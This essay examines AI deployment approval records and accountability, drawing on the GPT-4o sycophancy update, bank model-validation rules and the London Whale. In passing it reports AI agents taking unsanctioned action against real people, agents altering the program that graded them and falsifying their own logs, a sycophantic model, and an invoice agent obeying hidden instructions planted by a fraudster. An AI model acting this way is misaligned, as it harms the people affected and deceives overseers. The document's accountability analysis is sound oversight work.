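# Recording who approved an AI deployment, and whether it makes anyone accountable

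## Release decisions and what accountability means

A release decision is a decision to put an AI system, or a change to one, into use. The users may be the public, paying customers or the staff of the organisation that built the system. Many organisations document the decision in an approval record, which lists what they approved, the evidence for it, who approved it, when and under what conditions. Banks, medical device makers and government agencies all keep such records. People who call for approval records in AI usually expect them to make someone accountable. Whether the records do so depends partly on what accountability is and partly on how people behave once they are named as approvers.

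Much of the present argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. California's 2025 law on these models sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training, including any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### What counts as a release

A model can do consequential work without any launch, but lawmakers have mostly had in mind the familiar case of a public launch, when a company opens a new model to anyone with an account. The California law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding those who receive it mainly to develop or evaluate it.

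A developer can deploy a model inside its own company. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that most writers reserve the term "internal deployment" for systems that only the developer can use. The paper favours a definition that counts any model the developer uses for tasks that shape its own research, training or infrastructure, whether or not customers can use it too. Under the usual definition, a model would stop counting on the day it went on sale, even if it still wrote the developer's training code.

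An internal release can also have an approval step. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model's technical document, has a section on assessing the model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) before internal deployment. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes this as a new 24-hour review that took place before the company let the model act more widely as an agent on its own systems. IST adds that the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Whoever approved the wider use therefore did so before the most important evidence existed.

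Outsiders rarely see decisions to deploy AI internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts these with public launches, where visible problems draw criticism and companies often respond by fixing them. Internal use has no comparable outside check. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats as an open question whether the European Union's main AI statute covers internal use.

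A change to a system already in use is also a release, though companies do not always treat it as one. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists among the company's lessons that no launch is small, and explains that staff had not announced the update in advance because they expected it to be fairly subtle.

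A test run connected to the open internet is the least obvious case, because the people running it do not think of themselves as releasing anything, yet the system can reach strangers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It writes that for earlier models the risk "was judged to be acceptable", and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI does not say who made that judgement. It now intends to require staff to actively justify internet access rather than allow it by default.

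OpenAI has described a similar case in which nobody decided to grant access. Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for OpenAI, ran tests in which the models were supposed to have no internet connection, but a misconfiguration gave them one. No approval record could have shown who accepted that risk. At most, it could have shown who had earlier approved the test environment.

### The many hands behind "the company decided"

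In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI writes "we decided to launch", and that "we" appears to include many people. Developers had prepared several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and each change had looked beneficial individually. The combined model generally did well on the standard evaluations, but some of the expert testers who tried it before launch indicated that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. In an A/B test, which compares versions on live users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Somebody then had to weigh the testers' unease against the evaluation and A/B test results. OpenAI calls the decision to launch wrong but does not identify who made it. It also does not say whether anyone had deliberately left sycophancy out of the pre-launch tests, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

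In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose naming a person on every consequential AI decision. They argue that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. Earlier on, people choose which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Those choices may have left little to decide by the time the question reaches the decision-maker, the identifiable person with authority to say yes or no.

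Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. Thompson was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The common responses are to hold the person at the top responsible for everything or to hold the whole group responsible together, and Thompson thought both distort the idea of responsibility. He wanted to ask whether each individual's conduct helped cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily.

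Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extends the argument to large organisations and rebuts the excuses people offer. One is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". This is often true in an organisation, because staff are replaceable. But if it excuses one person, it excuses each of the others too, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary to the outcome had there been no other sufficient act. If two directors sign an approval that needed only one signature, both directors are causes.

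He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to find the person who caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but much easier to find those who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. This also helps with the GPT-4o update. There is probably no answer to who made ChatGPT sycophantic, but someone surely chose to launch the update over the testers' doubts, and OpenAI's staff presumably know who.

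Thompson accepts that even when an investigator uses this method to give each person a fair share of the blame, the shares may add up to much less than the harm. He therefore proposes appointing particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure and repair it, though he admits the irony of adding more hands. If they neglect the job, everyone will know whose job it was.

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that claims of a shortfall "in principle" are made too quickly and owe more to the method of analysis than to the facts. This dispute matters for approval records because better records should reduce the problem if it is mainly that nobody can find out who did what. But if each person really did only a little wrong, even a perfect record will show many small faults and nobody who did something seriously wrong.

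*No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) takes a more pessimistic view of accountability for AI agents. Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, it argues that some arrangements of people and systems make accountability unachievable, however hard anyone tries. The researchers checked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, against their list of 20 warning conditions and found 17. In the incident they examined, an OpenClaw agent had attacked a volunteer who maintained a software project, and nobody could identify the person operating the agent. The gap in accountability is real, but this is a single, extreme case. A company that releases a model has identifiable employees, managers and board members, and the difficulty there is that too many people could be held accountable.

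### What accountability means

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 paper by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or an organisation, and the forum is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a parliament. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrow enough to check, unlike the looser use of "accountability" to mean openness or good conduct in general.

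The definition requires an obligation because otherwise the actor could give any account they liked, or none. It also requires that the forum can ask questions, so that the account is not a monologue. Bovens's view of consequences is fairly broad. They may include fines, dismissal or a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act on it. Consequences only have to be possible, so an actor who gives a good account and faces none was still accountable.

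Transparency is not enough on this definition, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular body will examine it. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI explained its conduct in some detail and admitted a mistake, and bad publicity is a consequence of a sort. But the company chose what to disclose, it addressed the public at large, and no reader could require it to answer further questions. The account therefore meets only part of Bovens's standard. The standard would have been fully met if a board of directors had summoned the decision-maker, questioned them about the testers' doubts and had the power to remove them, even if nobody outside the company ever heard of it.

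Accountability is easy to confuse with causal responsibility, legal liability and blame. Suppose a hospital updates the software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the software places a man with a heart attack near the bottom of the list. A programmer at the supplier introduced the error, so she has causal responsibility, meaning that her work helped to produce the harm. A court may order the supplier to compensate the family. This is legal liability, which a company can bear even if no individual did anything wrong. The newspapers may blame the nurse who followed the ranking. Blame is a judgement that someone acted badly, and here it is probably unfair. The hospital's medical director, who approved the update, is accountable if an inspectorate can make her explain why she approved it, question her answer and restrict her role. She can be accountable even if she caused very little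 of the harm and deserves no blame.

The problem of many hands also arises here, because a forum must decide whom to call to account. Bovens describes four strategies. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, as courts often do. It can call the person at the top, who answers for everyone below. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks is defensible only in special cases such as small cabinets. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, as a medical tribunal does with a doctor. Bovens finds this last strategy the most morally adequate for sanctions, but it requires the most information, because someone has to establish what each person did. An approval record supports accountability from the top if it names a senior executive who answers for a whole area, and accountability by contribution if it names the person who weighed the evidence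 and approved the deployment.

### Three ways a record could matter

The most ambitious hope for an approval record is that it will change the decision before it is made. People are held accountable after they act, but Bovens observes that many anticipate a forum's disapproval and adjust their plans. A manager who must record a tester's objection and her reason for overruling it might take the objection more seriously or postpone the launch. She might also word her reason more carefully and launch anyway. Or she might become too cautious; Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients.

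A more modest hope is that a record will let people reconstruct the decision later, since memories fade, staff leave, and committees do not always note who argued for what. The record has to be made before the outcome is known and cover the earlier choices that shaped the final one. A form that covered only the final approval would have recorded the launch of the GPT-4o update but not the lack of any test for sycophancy.

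Finally, a record might help consequences reach the right person, but a good reconstruction of what happened does not guarantee this. Thompson gives the example of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, which interviewed hundreds of people, produced a 567-page report and chose not to assign individual blame. One of its chairs later explained that naming people would have broken up the commission. Consequences can also reach the wrong person. Nguyen and colleagues list scapegoating among the recognised obstacles to accountability in AI, and a signature from someone junior with no real power to refuse would make a scapegoat easy to find. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who favour named decision-makers, say that a record on its own gives only answerability, the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone entitled to ask. They write that "the name is decoration" if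 nothing can follow from the explanation.

Each of these is an empirical claim, and any of them could be true while the others are false. In *Does Public Accountability Work?*, Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008) complained that governments kept adding accountability arrangements while scholars lacked a good way to measure whether they worked, and some critics saw too little accountability while others saw too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the theories behind their proposal do not establish that it will succeed. To show that records change decisions, a researcher would have to compare the choices people make with and without a duty to justify them. To test the claim about reconstruction, investigators who were not present would have to try to work out from the file who knew what and when. Testing the claim about consequences would require finding out what happened to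 the people named in the record and to those who were not.

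## What an approval record contains

People who consult an approval record after a harm usually took no part in the decision. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), they need to be able to explain why the organisation said yes, find out how far the approval extends, work through the decision again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four tasks with a removal test. A question belongs on the list if a record that answers only the other nine would leave the reader unable to do one of the tasks. The paper's examples include clearing a photograph for publication, but the questions apply easily to releasing an AI system.

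### One release, two records

Suppose a company, Calder, sells an AI agent named Heron 3 that pays invoices for small businesses. Calder approves Heron on 12 May and launches it on 14 May. On 2 June a fraudster sends one customer an invoice containing hidden instructions, and Heron pays £3,200 into the fraudster's account, as a tester had warned it might.

Calder's approval record might read, in full, "Approved by the launch committee, 12 May". Or it might look like this:

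| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Heron 3, build 3.0.4, with a fingerprint of the model, its instructions and its payment settings |
| Permitted use | Paying suppliers' invoices for UK businesses; not payroll |
| Evidence relied on | Fraud test of 6 May (Heron paid 4 of 200 fake invoices); security review of 9 May |
| Residual risk | Heron may still obey hidden text in an invoice; tolerable because large payments wait for a person |
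| Objection and reply | Tom Reyes, tester, 8 May: postpone until fixed. Ines Okafor, 11 May: overruled, the £500 limit keeps any loss small |
| Decision-maker and authority | Ines Okafor, head of product, under a power the chief executive delegated on 2 January |
| Conditions | The customer must confirm any payment above £500 |
| Expiry | 12 August, or any earlier change to the model or its payment settings |
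| How to stop it | The engineer on call can switch off payments within ten minutes; last tested 5 May |
| Later events | (blank on 12 May) |

After the fraud, the customer's lawyer asks whether Calder knew of the warning. The one-line record doesn't show whether the committee discussed it for an hour or never heard of it. The full record has Reyes's objection next to Okafor's reply, both dated. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, also includes "substantive dissent where present" in its minimum record. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a reader to be able to see whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored each challenge. Auditors could use a record of dissent too. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that auditors search board and committee minutes for deployments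 that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns, but they couldn't identify these from minutes that said only "approved".

The lawyer then asks who overrode the warning. "The launch committee" could mean any of several people, some of whom may have voted against doing so. The full record includes Okafor's name and the source of her authority, so a reader can check that she was entitled to decide. A general policy cannot supply these details. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), leaves the final decision to "Executive Officers (or their delegates)". Staff can tell from this who may approve a model, but the record of a particular release would still have to name the officer or delegate who approved it.

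Her last question is whether Calder released the version it had approved. Even the full record cannot answer this alone. It contains a fingerprint, a short string computed from Heron's files that changes if anyone alters them. Investigators compute the fingerprint of the software customers were using on 2 June and find that it does not match the one in the record. On 13 May an engineer had raised the confirmation limit from £500 to £5,000 because trial customers disliked the delays. Nobody had approved the change. Under the old limit, Heron would have asked the customer before paying.

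Gomez and colleagues propose a similar check that compares the model version in use with the one that passed its safety evaluation. A fingerprint of the model alone would have missed the problem at Calder, because the engineer changed only a setting. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, would therefore also compare the versions of the agent's tool descriptions and of controls such as approval gates.

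Okafor overruled a correct warning, but she relied on a safeguard that someone else later weakened. With only the one-line record, Calder could have blamed her, the engineer or the whole committee, and nobody outside it could have contradicted that account.

### What the other fields establish

People tend to read approvals too broadly. Brandes gives the example of "released" coming to mean "cleared for any use", and wants every record to list what the approval does not establish. If Calder's sales staff start offering Heron for payroll, the permitted-use field shows that nobody approved that use.

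The evidence field should list what influenced the decision-maker, which *VITAL* distinguishes from evidence that was merely available. If Okafor never opened the security review, citing it would make her look more careful than she was. A list of the evidence also lets a reader catch mistakes. Brandes constructed a truthful record of a wrong decision. In it, a system flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule that covered only changes made after enrolment began. Anyone who checked the dates in the record against the rule would see that the change came before enrolment and should not have been flagged under that rule.

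A rating such as "low" for residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, is of little use without a reason. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the justification of a deployment as documenting and validating the reasoning for going ahead. Okafor reasoned that the £500 limit would keep losses small. A critic can challenge that reasoning directly, for instance by pointing out that a fraudster could send twenty invoices for £490 each.

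The conditions in an approval record are what had to stay true for the approval to hold. Brandes wants readers to be able to tell when an approval has lapsed even though nobody revoked it, and Heron's lapsed on 13 May, the day before launch. Writing a condition down does not enforce it. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An expiry date is for slower changes, such as fraudsters learning how the agent works. It requires someone to look at the evidence again, and a reader can tell if nobody did.

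The entry on stopping the release lets investigators work out how much of a loss came after staff could have acted. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, the entry should record that nobody can recall them. Later events, such as complaints, incidents and withdrawals, should go in as new dated entries, leaving the original text unchanged, so that readers can compare what the decision-maker expected with what happened. *VITAL* recommends updating the record when the decision changes, not every time someone modifies the underlying evidence.

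A form with all these headings can still be useless. Brandes had earlier designed a data format for decision records, and tested it by blanking everything the format allowed to be blank. The validation software accepted the result, although all 19 fields that should have answered the ten questions were empty. Brandes also looked at real records in a public database, where online platforms file the reasons that EU law requires them to give when they restrict content. In 18 of 25 statements, each from a different platform, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grading, so the count of 18 depends on some judgement.

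### Why the record has to come first

If Okafor had written the same record on 3 June, it might have been accurate, but nobody could have distinguished the reasons she had on 12 May from reasons she thought of after the fraud. American courts face the same problem when they review government agencies. As Brandes recounts, they judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that an agency may later elaborate on its original reasons but may not supply new ones.

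Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if staff log an objection after the decision, the record shows that someone heard it but not that it could have changed anything.

Software can ensure that a decision is recorded before anyone acts on it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether an AI agent may take each action it attempts, such as issuing a refund. The service stores its decision before it answers, and if it cannot store the decision, it gives no answer. Shaw made 155,946 requests over 70 runs while crashing, freezing or disconnecting parts of the system, and found that every delivered decision was in the record. In 287 cases, however, the service recorded a decision but the client never got an answer, so a reader cannot assume that a recorded action took place.

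Shaw studied thousands of small automatic decisions, but a company could apply the same rule to launches. Its release software could block any build whose fingerprint is not in an approval record. At Calder, this would have stopped the engineer's change from reaching customers. The log would need a separate entry for the launch, since a company may approve a model and never release it.

### How a log exposes later editing

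Someone can still change a record later, even if it was written on time. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One had seen people make mass changes to data to meet their performance targets, then reverse the changes after the audit. An append-only log is meant to prevent this by letting staff add entries but not alter or remove old ones. Many such logs use a hash chain, which lets an auditor detect alterations.

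A cryptographic hash function turns a text or file of any length into a short string, its hash. Heron's fingerprint is a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, while a change of one comma produces a completely different one, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to make two texts with the same hash. In the log that Shaw studied, each entry's hash is

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

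Here $e_i$ is the text of entry number $i$ in a standard format, $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the entry before it, the symbol $\|$ means that the software joins the two, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. Suppose Okafor's approval is entry 57 in Calder's decision log, the running series of its approval records, and someone later wants to remove the tester's objection:

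1. On 12 May the software joins the hash of entry 56 to the text of the approval, computes $h_{57}$ and stores it.
2. On 14 May Calder logs the launch as entry 58, and the software uses $h_{57}$ to compute $h_{58}$.
3. On 3 June someone deletes Reyes's objection from entry 57.
4. An auditor recomputes the hash of entry 57 from the edited text and gets a string that differs from the stored $h_{57}$.
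5. If the culprit has replaced $h_{57}$ too, the auditor finds the mismatch at entry 58 instead.

Someone who controls the whole log can make a forged version pass the auditor's test by recomputing every hash from entry 57 to the end. To expose the forgery, Calder has to regularly give its latest hash to someone it does not control, such as an outside auditor. If the auditor received $h_{60}$ on 31 May, the forged log will produce a different $h_{60}$, and the auditor will know that someone changed the history. Zhao and colleagues point out that without such a checkpoint, even a signed and hash-chained log may have been rewritten.

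Missing entries are harder to detect. If the newest entries disappear, the remaining chain is shorter but still valid. Shaw demonstrated this by setting a database to confirm entries before writing them to disk, and then crashing it. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain still passed verification. An outside checkpoint would reveal the loss of any entry it covered, but not of entries made after the checkpoint.

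A hash chain cannot verify an entry that nobody made. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in a log kept by an agent's own software. The log's hash chain flagged none, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The chain also cannot show whether an entry was true when someone wrote it. Brandes took a truthful record of a split decision, rewrote the dissent as agreement, and ran the false version through four automatic checks, which it passed. Only comparison with a record that the decision-maker had not written could have exposed the change. If Okafor had left out Reyes's objection on 12 May, Calder's log would have preserved the omission, and the lawyer would have had to find Reyes's original message. Medical device makers have detailed rules on signatures, but a signature connects an entry to a person without making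 the entry true. Zhao and colleagues note that a logged approval also does not show what the approver understood.

### System logs and system cards

Calder also has a system log, which automatically records each invoice that Heron reads and each payment it makes. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish between records *from* a system, such as this log, and records *about* it, which cover how people commissioned, built and deployed it. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a detailed example of the first kind. Its safety software for small language models stores a "Decision Trace" of each choice it makes while handling a request, including the policy, the evidence consulted and the outcome. One of these choices is "release", which refers to whether a single reply reaches the user. The traces do not identify who put the model into service.

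Investigators at Calder need both the approval record and the system log. The approval record shows that Heron should have asked before paying more than £500, and the log shows that it paid £3,200 without asking. Investigators also need to know who or what produced each record. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying AI agents, separates an agent's own account of an action from the authoritative record of what was carried out. If Heron reports that it cancelled a payment, the bank's records are better evidence of whether it did.

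A system card, the technical document that a developer publishes about a model, also differs from an approval record. Calder could publish one that reports that Heron paid 4 of 200 fake invoices but omits Reyes's objection and Okafor's reason for overruling it. Brandes excludes model cards, which are similar, from decision records because they do not record any particular decision. A safety case, a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough, is closer to an approval record. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes recommendations to make safety cases a key input to deployment decisions, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept the argument.

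### The proposal in "Who Can Say No?"

In their October 2026 paper, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose writing a record for every consequential AI decision before anyone acts on it. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, and the paper does not test the scheme. Its appendix lists fifty older institutions, from the jury to the aircraft's black box, which the authors call illustrations rather than evidence that such arrangements would work for AI.

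The record covers five stages of a decision: who provided the evidence, any challenge made in advance and who made it, who made the decision, whether anyone could still halt or reverse it, and the outcome. None of the stages covers the exact version of the system, so Calder could complete all five and still be unable to tell whether it had released what Okafor approved.

The public would see only a summary showing that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. An outside supervisor, whom the paper also proposes, would receive the evidence and the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished. In Calder's case the public would read that Okafor had overridden a warning, but not that it came from Reyes. The company could withhold other details only for a stated reason and period, and could never conceal that a record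 existed. Until such a supervisor exists, the confidential part would presumably stay with the company, where nobody independent would read it.

Serious harm would lead to a public review of the decision. Reviewers would ask whether the decision-maker had disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. They would not condemn a reasonable decision just because it turned out badly.

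The authors also want AI companies, their investors and their regulators to answer broader questions in public, such as who inside the organisation can stop a release. They would accept an answer only if it had four elements:

- a named owner, meaning a person and not a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement took effect, or will
- a number that someone else can measure
- a stop that someone has used, or tested under independent observation

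A company that has never used or tested its stop may say so, and the paper prefers that admission to an account of the company's procedures. It considers the number of decisions changed after a challenge the most informative number to report. A count of stops is ambiguous, because frequent stops could mean either vigilant supervision or poor earlier work.

AI agents need a further entry because they keep acting long after anyone has made a decision about them. The person who sets up an agent knows its purpose, but the agent retains only the instruction and may still be following it after that person has changed jobs. The paper cites a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents in use, and only a fifth had a set procedure for retiring agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and the paper advises treating the figures as rough.

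The proposed register gives every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, no more permissions than that purpose requires, and an expiry date. The agent stops on that date unless someone renews its entry. If the owner of a Heron agent left the customer's firm, for example, the agent would keep paying invoices only until its entry expired. The system monitoring the agent would record its actions, rather than the agent itself, because in OpenAI's tests earlier in 2026, agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs.

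## How banks approve models before use

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, to value investments and to estimate how much they could lose. Regulators use the term "model risk" for the harm that can follow when a model is wrong, or when staff use a sound model for the wrong purpose. From 2011, the main American guidance on controlling this risk was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. SR 11-7 explains in more detail who should do what.

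### One credit model, from design to re-approval

Suppose a bank, Marlow, wants a model that estimates how likely a small business is to default on a loan within a year. Two analysts build it, and the head of small-business lending is its owner. Under SR 11-7, the owner has "ultimate accountability" for how the bank uses the model and how well it performs.

The analysts first write down what the model is for. They then document the data, method, assumptions and tests in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and its limits. They note in the file that Marlow has lent to few firms less than two years old, so the model is based on little data about them. The head of lending records why she chose this model.

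A validator then examines it. She neither built the model nor will use it, and she has no stake in whether it passes. She reviews the analysts' evidence and runs tests of her own, including a back-test, which compares predictions with outcomes from a period that the developers did not use. Across 1,000 loans made in 2024, the model put the average risk of default at 4 per cent, so it predicted 40 defaults. In fact, 62 borrowers defaulted. If every firm had the same 4 per cent risk and defaults were independent of each other, the standard deviation of the total would be

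$$\sqrt{1000 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 6.2$$

The total would then fall between 28 and 52 about 95 times in 100. A result of 62 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still reflect a bad year for the economy, when many firms fail together. The validator therefore divides the loans by the age of the firm. The model predicted 30 defaults among the 800 older firms, and there were 32. It predicted 10 among the 200 younger firms, and there were 30. In her report, she explains the weakness and recommends that the bank not use the model for young firms.

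When validation finds significant deficiencies in a model, SR 11-7 advises a bank to forbid its use, or allow it only "under very tight constraints", until the deficiencies are fixed. If they can't be fixed, the bank should reject the model. Marlow's model committee, chaired by the chief risk officer, meets on 3 March. It approves the model only for firms at least two years old and gives the analysts until 30 September to improve it. The approval record contains the validator's finding, the restriction and the deadline.

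The regulators wrote little about who should give this approval. They expected a model's owner to make sure the model had gone through "appropriate validation and approval processes", and they wanted risk-control staff to have the authority to restrict its use. A bank could assign control duties to individuals, committees or both. The board or its delegates had to approve the bank's policy on models, but not each model. Marlow therefore has to specify in its own policy that the committee decides, and whether the chief risk officer can overrule it.

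After the meeting, a member of the risk staff enters the model in the bank's inventory, a central list of models in use, in development or recently retired. The entry gives the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the dates of past and planned validation, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. SR 11-7 also suggests naming the people responsible for different parts of building and validating the model, but it doesn't suggest naming the approver. Even if Marlow filled in every suggested item, a reader couldn't tell who had approved the model unless the entry pointed to the committee's record.

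Once the model is in use, staff compare its predictions with actual defaults and with other models' estimates. They also record every override, which here means a loan officer rejecting the model's recommendation. Suppose officers lend to 120 firms that the model would have turned down, and those firms repay as reliably as other borrowers. The model is probably too harsh on such firms, and the regulators treated this kind of pattern as a sign that a model needs revision. Under SR 11-7, banks should also log every change to a model's code and let only approved people make changes. At Calder, a similar control on settings could have stopped the engineer from raising the payment limit.

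In September the analysts finish a new version, trained on additional data about young firms. Because this is a material change, a validator has to test it before the bank uses it. She runs both versions on the same loans and compares their predictions with what happened. If the new version predicts better, the committee decides whether to approve it and the risk staff update the inventory. Otherwise, it is not ready to replace the old one. Even without a new version, SR 11-7 calls for a review at least once a year. Internal auditors check that validation took place on time and that the inventory is accurate and complete, but they do not repeat the validation.

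### Effective challenge

The validator's work matters only if it can change what the bank does. SR 11-7 defines "effective challenge" as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about appropriate changes. Effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence.

Challengers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and the bank rewards criticism. If Marlow paid its validator a bonus for each model launched, she would have a reason to overlook the defaults among young firms. The regulators suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their reviews instead. Competence means technical skill and knowledge of the business. A good statistician who knew nothing about lending might not have thought to divide the loans by the age of the firm. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation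 and the support of senior managers. If the validator lacked influence, the bank could ignore even an excellent report and use the model for every applicant.

The people who use a model are less reliable critics of it. Marlow's loan officers would complain if the model turned away good customers, but would have little reason to complain if it approved too many loans and helped them meet their sales targets. The regulators warned of this asymmetry in 2011 and advised banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well.

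An organisation chart can show that validators are separate from developers, but it is poor evidence that they influence the bank's decisions. According to SR 11-7, better evidence is a pattern of cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or how it used one. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to report a similar measure, the number of decisions changed after a challenge. If this number became a target, validators could raise it by demanding trivial changes.

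### The London Whale

Less than ten months after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan Chase approved a model that became a notorious example of failed validation. The bank's Chief Investment Office had built up positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies are likely to default. They were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. JPMorgan limited the office's value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss it should rarely exceed in a day, and in January 2012 the office went over its limit. At the end of that month, the bank's Model Review Group approved a new VaR model that was already in development. The new model roughly halved the office's estimated risk, which brought it back under the limit.

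JPMorgan's own task force and a US Senate subcommittee reported on the affair in 2013. The task force found that the model's developer had never built a VaR model before. Staff ran the model in a series of spreadsheets, copying data between them by hand. The reviewers considered this error-prone but approved the model, with a plan for the office to automate the process. They also required only limited back-testing. The office was still using the spreadsheets when the bank abandoned the model in May 2012.

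The reviewers missed a mistake in one spreadsheet. To measure how much a rate had moved, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so every result was half what it should have been. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, for example, the spreadsheet gave 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8 per cent, instead of 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5 per cent. Markets therefore looked less volatile than they were, and VaR came out too low.

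The bank lost more than $6 billion on the positions, which traders had chosen and managers had let grow. The model did not cause that loss, but it removed a warning when the bank most needed one. The traders had little reason to question a model that made their risk look smaller, the asymmetry regulators had described the year before.

The approval record later helped investigators establish that the reviewers had noticed the manual process before approving the model, so nobody could plausibly claim that the problem had been invisible. The record did much less to protect the bank at the time, because the model stayed in use while the office failed to keep its promise to automate the process. If the approval had required the model to be switched off on a fixed date, someone would have had to finish the work or request an extension and defend it. Even that requirement would not have revealed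 the faulty formula, because a record can only list defects that somebody has found.

The reviewers' position in the bank mattered too. The task force thought pressure from the office might have made them hurry and be more tolerant of the operational flaws. They were competent enough to spot the manual process, but they apparently lacked the influence, or the will, to hold up a model that an important office wanted. This one spectacular case cannot show how often the process works, because outsiders seldom hear about the bad models that validators stop.

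### What the regulators changed in 2026

The new guidance is 12 pages long, down from 21. The agencies say they revised it because of 15 years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and they want each bank to fit its practices to its own risks. The two texts compare as follows on the points that matter most for an approval record.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
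|---|---|---|
| Names in the inventory | Suggests naming the people responsible for parts of development and validation | Asks for enough information to understand the risks, without mentioning names |
| Board of directors | "Ultimately responsible"; the board or its delegates approve model policies and review them every year | Does not mention a bank's board |
| Documentation | Without it, managing model risk "will be ineffective" | It "helps to support" managing model risk |
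| Use before validation | Where testing is not feasible, for example for lack of data: document this, tell users and senior management, and add other controls | Possible in some circumstances, such as "an urgent business need": tell relevant stakeholders and choose suitable controls |
| Validator independence | Validators should generally not be responsible for the model's development or use, or have a stake in the result | Quality depends on the rigour of the review and not on organisational structure |

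Some of these differences are smaller than they look. SR 26-2 no longer suggests listing names in the inventory, but it still describes identifying who is responsible for key activities, from development to monitoring, as sound governance. It also keeps effective challenge, which requires expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and the standing to bring about change. The 2011 text was also flexible about independence, which it described as a way to get the incentives right, and it allowed developers to do some validation work if an independent person reviewed it critically.

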